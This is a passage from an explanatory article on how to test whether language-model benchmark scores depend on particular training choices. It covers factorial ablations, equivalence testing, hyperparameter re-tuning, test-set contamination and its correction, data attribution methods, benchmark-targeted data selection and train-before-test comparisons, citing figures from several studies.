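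Most of the other gains did add up, but only approximately. Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights, lowered the loss by 0.051 on average. If interactions among three or more factors are negligible, its gain was about 0.063 in models with ordinary attention layers and 0.038 in models where a different kind of memory layer replaced most of those layers.

That "if" matters because of aliasing, which means that certain effects can't be distinguished using the chosen recipes. Each of Sengupta's 16 recipes has an odd number of improvements switched on. The gate is therefore on exactly when an even number of the other four are on, so its apparent effect could be a joint effect of those four. Separating the two would require training some of the 16 missing recipes, because more seeds of the same recipes would leave the effects aliased.

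An average effect can also be the wrong number for a decision. In the invented example, the textbooks add 20 points without the worked solutions and 2 points with them. The average is 11 points, which is not their effect in either case. A developer deciding whether to drop the textbooks from the full recipe needs the 2-point figure, because that recipe includes the worked solutions.

A claim about a method in general requires an estimate of its average effect across a wide range of training pipelines. *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP* (Wankmüller, 2022) compares a pipeline to a patient and a method to a treatment. One pipeline's result is a poor guide to the method's average effect, just as one patient's response is a poor guide to the average response to a treatment. Estimating the average would take a random sample of pipelines, each run with and without the method.

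### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

Suppose the model trained without textbooks scores 1 point lower, and the difference is not statistically significant. The score may still depend on the textbooks. A significance test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this assumption. When there are few runs and a lot of noise, the data rarely contradict it.

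*Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, by Hermann, Hu and Mozer, uses made-up scores to show how a weaker analysis can miss a difference between two models. Each model has five scores, and the averages are 51 and 41. The 10-point gap is not significant when the scores are treated as independent, but it is clearly significant when they are matched by data split and starting weights.

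A standard significance test assumes that the result didn't change, whereas an equivalence test assumes that it moved by at least the tolerance and checks whether the data rule this out. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. With a tolerance of 3 points, one test has to reject a fall of 3 or more and the other a rise of 3 or more, each at the 5 percent level. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −3 and +3.

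| Estimated change | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 to +4 | No | Not shown |
| −1 | −2.5 to +0.5 | No | Yes |
| −2 | −2.6 to −1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| −6 | −8 to −4 | Yes | No |

A difference can be real but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, changes the language of the test while keeping the model the same. Four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points and passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points.

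The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome, so it has to be set before the comparison. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared variants of a model that route text to specialised sub-networks in different ways. Five of ten pairs counted as equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 in loss, and all ten did at 0.03.

People often claim that two models perform equally well without saying how large a difference they would accept. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the claims came with a numerical margin set in advance.

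Singh also calculates how many questions such a claim needs. If p is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and m is the tolerance, the formula is

n = p × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

A compressed model and its original typically disagree on 14 percent of MMLU questions (p = 0.14), so a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,164 questions. GPQA, a harder test, needs only about a third as many because the two models disagree less often there. Singh intends these sample sizes to give two truly equal models an 80 percent chance of passing, but the chance is only 60 percent because the estimated difference can fall outside the tolerance in either direction. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 in the formula corrects this and raises the requirement for MMLU to about 3,000 questions.

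These counts suit a comparison of two finished models, but a claim about training recipes must also account for run-to-run error. If that error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the 90 percent interval for the difference between two single runs is at least ±4.7 points, so comparing one run of each recipe can't show that a score holds within 3 points.

### Capability self-assessment

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger model. This training can damage the ability the model is supposed to judge. After fine-tuning on the correct decisions alone, models kept on average 34 percent of their original performance in mathematics, while after reinforcement learning they kept about 101 percent.

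A model's average score can stay the same while its answers to individual problems change, so Yang and colleagues also compared results problem by problem. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of two Qwen models, one on mathematics and one on science. They then compared each version with its original on 490 mathematics problems and 722 coding problems, for a total of 4,848 comparisons.

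One analysis counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This label changed for 4.5 percent of problems after training. But five attempts are a noisy measure, and two rounds of testing the same untrained model would disagree on about 5.4 percent of problems. The labels therefore changed slightly less often than they would from noise alone, and the confidence intervals rule out an excess above roughly 2 to 3 percentage points.

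In another analysis, they gave each model 32 attempts per problem and tested whether its success rate changed. Thousands of tests produce many false alarms, so they corrected for this. After the correction, 32 of the 4,848 comparisons showed a change, all in coding.

The other 4,816 success rates did not necessarily stay the same, as Yang and colleagues warn. The tests could detect only very large changes. Under Fisher's exact test, which they used, a problem that went from 16 successes in 32 attempts to 29 would not have counted as changed after the correction.

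The limit on excess churn is better evidence of stability because it shows how large a change could have gone unnoticed. It would be enough for someone who can tolerate a change of 5 points, but not 1. It also applies only to a coarse label, which is whether the model solves a problem at least once in five tries. A model that succeeds on half its attempts will do that 97 percent of the time, so a fall in its success rate from 90 to 50 percent would rarely change the label.

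### Varying the training and the test

An ablation with one fixed test shows what the score on that test depends on. *ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design, running the same several tests on models trained on different data. The models sort images from swallowed capsule cameras into ten classes of abnormality. One source, Kvasir-Capsule, supplied 72 percent of the images in the public validation set, and all 41 of its recordings in the collection had frames in both the training and the validation data.

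The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct in each class, over ten seeds.

| Training data | Training images | Public validation set | Same set without Kvasir-Capsule images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 37,607 | 82.5 | 74.5 |
| Random sample of everything | 10,596 | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| Everything except Kvasir-Capsule | 10,591 | 61.2 | 75.9 |

Each column varies the training with the test fixed, and each row varies the test with the models fixed. Removing Kvasir-Capsule lowers the score by 21 points on the public set but raises it by 1.4 on images from the other sources. The source therefore looks essential on one test and slightly harmful on the other, so the training data and the test interact, as the two data sources did in the invented example. Detecting this interaction required no extra training because the same models were used for both tests.

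The random sample controls for the amount of data. It lowers the score on the public set by 4.6 points, so most of the 21-point loss comes from which images are missing. Choi and colleagues also kept the number of images per class the same as in the reduced set but drew most of them from Kvasir-Capsule. This gave 73.4 on the public set but only 38.8 on the other sources, probably because different sources dominated different classes and the models could learn to recognise the source instead of the abnormality. Replacing just 66 ulcer images with 66 from another source then lowered the public score by 6.9 points and raised the score on the other sources by 9.8.

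The training and validation data share recordings, so familiar images could have inflated the score. Choi and colleagues reject the 21 points as a measure of that inflation, because removing the source also removes useful examples. The small gain on the other sources depends on the measure, since balanced accuracy rose by 1.4 points but plain accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

These results come from image classifiers on one medical benchmark, so the numbers won't carry over to language models, but the design can. *Beyond Benchmarks* applies a factorial design to the evaluation itself and reports that choices such as question format and answer length can change a language model's accuracy by up to 70 percent.

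### Keeping or re-tuning the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the weights. A developer who removes some data can keep the old settings or search for the best ones for the new recipe. To take new invented numbers:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With textbooks | 60 | 62 |
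| Without textbooks | 61 | 58 |

If the developer keeps the high rate, removing the textbooks lowers the score by 4 points. If the original recipe used the low rate, removing them raises it by 1 point. With the best rate for each recipe, removing them lowers it by 1 point.

The argument for keeping the same settings is that only the data changes, so the data must be responsible for any difference beyond chance. Keeping them also takes much less compute than re-tuning. Re-tuning can introduce bias if one version gets more tuning than the other, and Hermann and colleagues include comparing a tuned algorithm with an untuned one among their examples of confounded experiments.

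One reason to re-tune is that the same settings don't suit every recipe equally well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of the same web corpus, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) likewise found that arbitrary settings can lead to arbitrary conclusions about the quality of data used to train models to follow instructions.

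Comparisons of optimisers, the rules for updating a model's weights, show how much a poorly tuned baseline can distort a whole literature. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, re-examined claims that new optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one, AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely used AdamW baseline made it up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned baseline, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Using the same settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

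Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, offers a workable compromise in which researchers tune the settings that would otherwise make the comparison unfair, often including the learning rate, separately for each version. They fix the rest and accept that the conclusion may not hold at other values. Each version should get the same tuning budget, because the best of twenty noisy runs will look better than the best of five even if the recipes are equally good. Rerunning the chosen settings with fresh seeds for the final comparison removes that advantage. Sengupta tuned the learning rate for each optimiser but not for each architecture, so an unsuitable rate could explain part of the gate's poor result.

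Whether to re-tune depends on the claim. Keeping the original settings shows what the textbooks contributed to one particular run, but an estimate of how good a model the developer could have built without them should include re-tuning, because the developer would have re-tuned too. The choice matters especially for safety verdicts. If removing some chemistry data pushes a model below a danger threshold only at the old learning rate, the removal offers little protection against anyone willing to try a few other rates.

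## Would the score hold if certain training data had been left out?

A model can learn mathematics from textbooks in its training data, but it can also learn the answers to a test if the data includes copies of the questions. Much of the evidence about leaving data out comes from research on this second case, called contamination.

Contaminated training data can contain exact copies or paraphrases of test questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts derived material as contamination, such as fragments of solutions, records of discussions and examples distilled from other models. This derived material can remain in the training data after a developer has deleted every original question.

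Developers usually look for contamination by searching for shared strings of text, such as the runs of 13 matching words that GPT-3's developers looked for. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such searches miss in the public training data of a model called Olmo 3. They searched 1 percent of its pretraining data and all of its post-training data for "semantic duplicates", which are examples that would teach a model enough to solve a particular test question, however different the wording. They found at least one for 76 percent of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 11 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent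 for MBPP.

Even a perfect search would establish only that the model was exposed to a question. The model might have answered correctly anyway, or it might have forgotten the question by the end of training. If D is the training data and C is the contaminated part, the effect on the score is

effect of C = score(D) − score(D without C)

Answering this directly requires the score of a similar model trained without the data, and usually nobody has trained one. Developers often instead compare one model's scores on test questions that they found in the training data with its scores on questions that they didn't. This can mislead because the two groups may differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the training data, so a model would do better on the duplicated problems even if it had learned nothing from the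 duplicates.

### Planting test questions

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which questions leak into the training data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled seven multiple-choice benchmarks and divided the questions into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They left out one group of 10,000 questions and inserted the others between 4 and 144 times. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for a fixed computing budget.

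| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

For the largest model, four copies of a question added almost 16 points, more than the 10 points gained by making the model 13 times bigger. These gaps apply only to the leaked questions, so if a quarter of a test's questions had leaked four times each, the model's overall score would rise by about 4 points.

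The effect shrinks as the amount of other training text grows. With 12 copies, the smallest model had a gap of 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, and no detectable gap at 15 times that amount. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 for the similar-sized model in the table. To save money, they ran this experiment and nine others in a single training run. That works only if the experiments don't interact. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this with shorter runs and found that any interactions were negligible.

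Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, went further and trained pairs of models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, in which only one model of each pair was trained on planted test questions and other planted text. The planted text made up at most 0.08 percent of the training data, so the text it replaced hardly matters. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of the test questions raised accuracy on three of the planted tests. As in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, bigger models memorised more and larger training sets weakened the effect.

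Test problems seem to need more repetition in training to raise scores when a model has to write out a solution instead of choosing from a list. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models with 34 to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores stayed near zero with ten copies or fewer and jumped to near the maximum at around 100. The models' recall of memorised solutions also depended on sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

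### Forgetting and resurfacing

Dilution happens because models forget, which researchers can observe during training. Bordt and colleagues planted questions in an early part of a 124-million-parameter run and then continued with clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of new text, even questions that the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage never quite disappeared. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, partway through the training of the much larger OLMo-7B. Scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87 percent of that gain was gone after another 25,000 training steps.

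Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. By step T, the update from step t has shrunk to a fraction of its original size:

(1 − γₜ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₜ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_T λ)

Here γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5 percent of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this formula implies. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. This estimate is a heuristic, since an early update also affects all the later ones.

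When questions appear in training matters for the same reason. In the Hubble models, questions inserted only in the first quarter of training had no effect by the end, while questions inserted only in the last quarter had a larger effect than questions spread evenly. Bordt and colleagues found that evenly spread copies had the largest effect, so it is unclear which timing is worst.

Including test questions in the training data can raise a model's score after post-training even if it made no clear difference at the end of pretraining. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the mathematics test GSM8K and the programming test MBPP. By the end of pretraining, these contaminated versions scored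 about the same as the clean ones. Both versions then went through identical post-training that contained no test questions, and afterward the contaminated versions scored 2 to 4 points higher in nearly every case.

Changing the random seed can produce gaps at least this large in models of about this size, and the reported error bars don't include seed variation. The effect is likely real because the gaps go in the same direction across models, but its size is uncertain. Kocyigit and Yildirim also compared the models on GSMPlus, an edited version of GSM8K that they had not added to the training data. After fine-tuning on example answers, the contaminated models gained an advantage only on the original test, which suggests recall. After reinforcement learning, they were also ahead on the edited test, so they may have learned something useful from the leaked questions, which were in the exact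 format of the evaluation.

Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training set, which contains different problems from the test set. This lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it for models that had seen more, because forgetting the test solutions hurt them more than the practice helped.

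Contamination during post-training has less time to fade. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 42.5 on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each benchmark, it averaged 53.3. The second version had less clean data, so the 10.8-point difference isn't purely the effect of the leak. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2, so leaked tests can produce much, but not all, of the gain from far more clean training.

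### Whether paraphrases raise scores

The pretraining experiments suggest that a model memorises the wording of a leaked question without learning to solve it. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed their numbers, every contaminated model's score fell back to about zero. Wei and colleagues instead trained models on paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models still failed on the original questions.

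Spiesberger and colleagues found something quite different when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or equivalents of half the questions in a test, then measured its accuracy on both halves. MuSR is a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, seen half | MuSR, unseen half | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
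| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Equivalent questions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions whose equivalents it had never seen, so remembering answers can't explain the gain. Training on text about similar topics that contained no equivalent questions made almost no difference. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on equivalent questions barely helped, and training on one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

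The conflict with the pretraining results probably comes from the training examples. Spiesberger and colleagues had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write step-by-step reasoning for each question, and Olmo 3 may have learned from it how to reason about that type of puzzle. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were also too small to solve MATH problems except from memory.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the MuSR gain "shallow generalization" because it didn't carry over to a related test of detective puzzles. This evidence is weak, as they acknowledge, because Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on those puzzles and guessing would give about 24. Training on questions equivalent to MBPP's also raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55 to 67, which looks more like better programming than a shallow gain.

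They also tested a more realistic proportion of equivalent examples. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 examples in Olmo's training data were equivalent to any given MBPP question, and reproduced this rate for MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 clean fine-tuning examples with equivalents of MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained only on clean examples. For the Olmo model, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse. Although the rate per question was realistic, equivalents made up 5 percent of all the fine-tuning examples, which is a large share for one test.

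A developer who claims that a score doesn't depend on leaked questions has to say what counts as a leak, because the score could hold when the developer removes exact copies from the training data but fall by 10 points when the developer also removes equivalent questions.

### Correcting a contaminated score

A developer who can't afford a clean sibling can still plant a few questions and use them as a measuring instrument. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose inserting some test questions a known number of times and withholding others. After training, the developer compares how probable the model finds the text of each group. This gives a way to estimate p, the probability that any other test question was in the training data. The developer also estimates q, the probability that a clean model would have answered the question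 correctly, with the help of a second language model. The corrected score is the average over all questions of

p × q + (1 − p) × y

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't. The formula trusts the model's own answer when a question looks clean and replaces it with a prediction when the question looks leaked.

They tested the method on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble pair, in which the model trained without the leaked questions gives the true score. When 30 percent of MMLU questions were leaked at random and copied at least 64 times, the uncorrected score was typically wrong by 13.1 points and the corrected score by 1.8. When each leaked question appeared only once, the correction increased the error from 1.8 to 2.3 points, because such light exposure is almost impossible to detect.

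Dropping the leaked questions can still leave the score much too high if they are harder than the rest. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model that hasn't seen them would get 45 right, and 50 hard ones, of which it would get 10 right. Its true score is 55%. If 30 of the hard questions leak and the model memorises them all, it scores 79%. Dropping those 30 leaves 70 questions with 49 correct answers, a score of 70%, because the remaining test is easier than the original. In the simulation where hard questions leaked, the typical error was 29 points without correction, 22 after giving suspected questions less weight, and 15 with the full formula.

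Ten planted questions were enough to estimate p, but estimating q took several hundred. The method has so far handled only exact copies, and it requires the developer to plant the questions before training starts.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

Retraining a model without some of its training data shows how that one removal affects the score. To rank thousands of documents by their effect on a score, researchers use data attribution, which tries to predict the result of retraining without doing it each time.

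The usual starting point gives each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is left out. Let f be some output of the trained model, such as its loss on a test question. For a removed set of examples S, a first-order (straight-line) approximation is

f(without S) ≈ f(all data) − Σ gᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

Here gᵢ is the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ when all the weights are 1. It is the rate at which the output changes as example i counts slightly more or less. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the full list of these rates the metagradient, because it is a gradient taken through the entire training procedure.

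Influence functions calculate the rates from the finished model alone:

gᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

The term ∇ℓᵢ is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on example i fastest, and ∇f is the equivalent direction for the output f. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in every direction. An example has a large influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that matters for the test question. For a language model, H is far too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) describes methods that leave H out and score each training example by how similar its gradient is to the gradients of the examples of interest.

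To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which training examples were included. Each example's coefficient is its estimated effect on the output. This can take thousands of training runs, but once the regression is fitted, predicting the effect of another removal takes almost no compute.

*MAGIC* (2025) differentiates through the training run step by step, so it doesn't have to assume that the finished model is at the minimum of a simple, bowl-shaped loss. This takes about as much compute as training the model, and according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, its predictions match the real effects of removing data almost perfectly.

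The standard check for data attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score, which, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, tests whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. Researchers usually calculate it as a rank correlation, so a method that underestimates every effect by half could still get a perfect score. That would be a serious flaw for anyone who needs to know whether a benchmark result stays within 3 points of its original value.

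Other checks remove particular examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removes the 20 to 100 examples that a method ranks highest, up to 0.6 percent of the training set, and retrains to see how much the loss rises. It does this for only four test passages. *LoRIF* (2026) removes one example at a time from the training data of a small GPT-2 model. Chance variation between runs can hide the small effect of a single example, so the experiment repeats each of the 50 removals with 50 seeds. Including the 50 models trained on the full data, there are 2,550 runs.

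Straight-line predictions get less accurate as removals grow, because the rates describe only tiny changes around the full dataset. Redundant data makes the errors much larger. In the invented example of the textbooks and worked solutions, adding the two separate effects predicts a loss of 4 points for removing both, but the actual loss is 22. Contamination can cause the same problem, since removing one of ten copies of a test question may change nothing even if the model would fail the question with all ten removed.

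The standard check can easily miss this failure. If each random subset keeps half of the examples, only about one subset in 1,000 leaves out all ten copies. A claim about a whole group of documents therefore needs a check that removes the whole group. *GUDA* uses this comparison for categories of images, such as an artistic style.

Influence functions can also be inaccurate for neural networks, because their formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a loss surface with a single valley. That assumption holds for convex problems like logistic regression, where *MAGIC* notes that influence functions are accurate. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, developers often stop training before reaching the bottom of one, and a small change in the data can make training end at a different point.

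Bordt and colleagues question whether it makes sense to attribute a heavily trained model's answers to single training examples. If a model gives the same answer to a test question whether or not that question was in its training data, there is no individual effect to attribute. Thousands of related documents could still have an effect together.

### Choosing data to match the test

Developers can also raise a score by selecting training documents that resemble a benchmark, without including any of its questions. Researchers at Apple studied this openly in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), using a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The method converts benchmark examples and 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the documents by their similarity to each benchmark example and scores each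 document by its best rank. It then trains a simple classifier on these scores and uses it to pick the top 10 percent of a much larger collection.

The table compares DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter for high-quality text, with BETR when it targets ten common benchmarks and when it targets 39 others. All the models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Training text | Average on the ten common tests | Average on the 39 other tests |
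|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similar to the ten common tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 other tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

A model trained on unfiltered text scored 63.3 on the ten common tests. Across a range of smaller models, selecting training data to target those tests matched the DCLM-Baseline scores with 55 percent of the computing power.

Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gain. The method used the benchmarks' training questions. At a smaller scale, using the test questions instead raised the average only from 62.3 to 62.4. Deleting documents that shared strings with the test questions lowered it from 62.5 to 62.3. But string matching missed nearly all the equivalent questions in Olmo's data, so paraphrases and derived material could still have contributed.

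The targeted model is better at questions like those in the ten tests, but its score on them is a poorer guide to how it does on anything else. It beat the DCLM-Baseline model by 1.7 points on those ten tests and lost by 2.1 points on the 39 others, so someone who looked only at the ten would have picked the wrong model for general use. Targeting a single benchmark produced more extreme results. A model trained on data chosen for HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, scored 28.7 on MMLU, barely above guessing, while one trained on data chosen for MMLU scored 53.0.

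This kind of selection has a reasonable defence. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the view that developers should include every common task in the training data. If they did, a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks might not matter much. The BETR results give this view some support. Data chosen for the 39 varied tests did as well as DCLM-Baseline on the ten tests it hadn't targeted, and those results generally improved as the researchers targeted more tests.

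Benchmarks also influence ordinary data selection. The developers of DCLM-Baseline chose the examples for their quality filter by trying out candidates and checking benchmark scores. Most modern scores probably depend partly on data chosen with the test in mind, so it is hard to say what a model would score without that targeting. Reporting results on tests that played no part in choosing the data is a more practical safeguard. For contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues similarly recommend a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

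## Do model rankings hold when every model gets the same preparation?

A developer can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so adding thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data will probably raise a model's MMLU score, even if the model learns no new facts from them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Unlike contamination, it can't be fixed by deleting leaked test questions.

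When some models have had more training on the tested task than others, their ranking partly reflects that difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing scores, a procedure now known as train-before-test.

### Why practice isn't cheating

Training on the test task means using knowledge about the evaluation in any way during training. The developers of the Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo models included example instructions and answers in their pretraining data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures gave better benchmark scores.

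These are reasonable things to do. People want models that answer questions, and predicting the next word of a web page is poor practice for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone could reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

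*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines a narrower practice, deliberately training on benchmark datasets, and treats it as leaderboard manipulation by a developer who wants a better overall rank and incurs a cost for each dataset. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that unequal preparation distorts rankings, but they want to correct for it rather than blame developers.

### Older models catch up

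They measured the distortion by testing 56 base models released between 2021 and 2024, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Current models score far higher, but the comparison is still unusually direct evidence of how practice affects rankings.

They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention this kind of training at around that time. Newer models often had more pretraining compute, so they fitted an equation that separates its effect from that of the release period:

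A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the log compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute, which was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K.

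Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Many older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while newer models gained little.

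The order of individual models changed too. On MMLU, models moved 4.8 places on average and as many as 16. Qwen 1.5 had looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia, and every Pythia model had scored about as well as guessing. After identical fine-tuning, the three families had similar accuracy for a given amount of compute.

The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better. To check, the researchers gave the newer models the best of five learning rates and left the older ones with their original rates. This moved the estimated MMLU gap only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. Identical fine-tuning also narrowed the gap when the researchers grouped models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text had led mostly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and the fine-tuning removed most of that lead.

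The newer models can still be an improvement. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pretraining compute, and it is much cheaper to run because it has 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

### Making the gap appear and disappear

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether practice could create the gap between older and newer models. They took the older models, kept one copy of each unchanged, and fine-tuned another on the practice data. The fine-tuned copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than the real ones, probably because not every newer model had been trained on such data. The researchers then fine-tuned both sets of copies further, which reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each test. This correction can therefore remove an advantage known to come from practice.

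They also changed the format of the tests. Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag by checking which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options (cloze evaluation). Newer models had no significant lead under cloze evaluation. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice data cut both leads to about 1 point.

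Conversely, switching MMLU itself from multiple choice to cloze format cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. The newer models were apparently better at choosing a letter from a list but didn't know much more than the older ones. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since the questions were the same in both formats.

The case is weaker for GSM8K, where no such change of format was available. Hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples teach mathematics as well as the format of the test. If newer models led because they had learned more mathematics, their lead reflected a real difference in skill, and fine-tuning closed it by teaching older models the same skill. The equal scores would then show how easily the older models could catch up, but not that the original lead was an illusion.

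On newer and harder tests, the same fine-tuning had mixed results:

| Test | Lead of newer models (points) | Gap after identical fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps remained statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest this is because the practice data didn't suit these tests. For example, MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but it means someone has to judge whether the practice data is relevant enough to each test. A gap that remains after fine-tuning could reflect a real difference in ability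 or unsuitable practice data.

### Assumptions behind the causal claim

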